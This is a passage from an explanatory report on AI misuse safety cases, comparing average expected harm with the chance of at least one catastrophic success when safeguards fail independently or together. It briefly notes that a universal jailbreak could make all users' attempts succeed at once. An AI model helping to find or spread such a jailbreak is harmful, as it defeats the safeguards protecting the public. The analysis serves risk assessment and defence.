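### Many small harms or one disaster

R is an average, which suits harms that are frequent and individually small. If a filter halves the number of successful frauds, it roughly halves the losses, and the developer can check the estimate against each year's losses. An average is less informative about rare disasters. A 1% yearly chance of losing 100,000 lives has the same expected number of deaths as losing 1,000 lives every year, but with the 1% chance, decades would usually pass before there were any deaths to count.

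If a single success could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one matters more than the expected number. That chance depends on whether misusers succeed independently. Suppose there are 100 misusers, each with a 1% chance of success. On average one of them succeeds, but the possible outcomes are very different:

| How the safeguards fail | Chance of at least one success | Average successes if there are any |
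|---|---|---|
| Independently for each misuser | 63% | 1.6 |
| Together for each group of ten | 10% | 10 |
| Together for all 100 | 1% | 100 |

The 63% comes from the same formula we used for 100 attempts at a leaky filter. Complete dependence could come from a universal jailbreak that everyone learns at once. The middle row could describe ten services, each with ten misusers and its own filter.

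Which row is worst depends on the kind of harm. For fraud, the average loss is the same in all three, although a sudden wave of 100 successful attacks might be harder to deal with. Failing together is better if one success would be as bad as 100, because it makes a disaster much less likely. It could be far worse if hospitals or emergency services could cope with one attack but not with 100.

The 1% in the last row is only an illustration. AISI's results suggest that someone could find a universal jailbreak for most systems, so the risk from shared failures depends on who finds it first, how widely they share it, and how soon the developer responds.

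The safety case assumes that projects succeed independently, but dropping that assumption would not change its expected harm if each project's chance of success stayed the same. A developer who used R alone would therefore see no difference between the three rows. The simulation of a sudden failure is more useful here because it shows what happens when everyone's chance rises together.

The number of people who try also affects how much a better filter helps. If 1,000 misusers each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will. Halving each person's chance reduces the expected number of successes from ten to five, but the chance of at least one success is still 99.3%.

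The 20-day delay in the earlier illustration has the same limitation. It prevents 63% of successes, but with 100 projects a year, about 14 would still succeed, so it would do almost nothing to prevent a disaster that requires only one success. If one project began every five years on average, the same delay would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster from about 7% to 3%. For rare disasters, a developer therefore needs a good estimate of how many people would seriously try, and red-teaming can't provide one.
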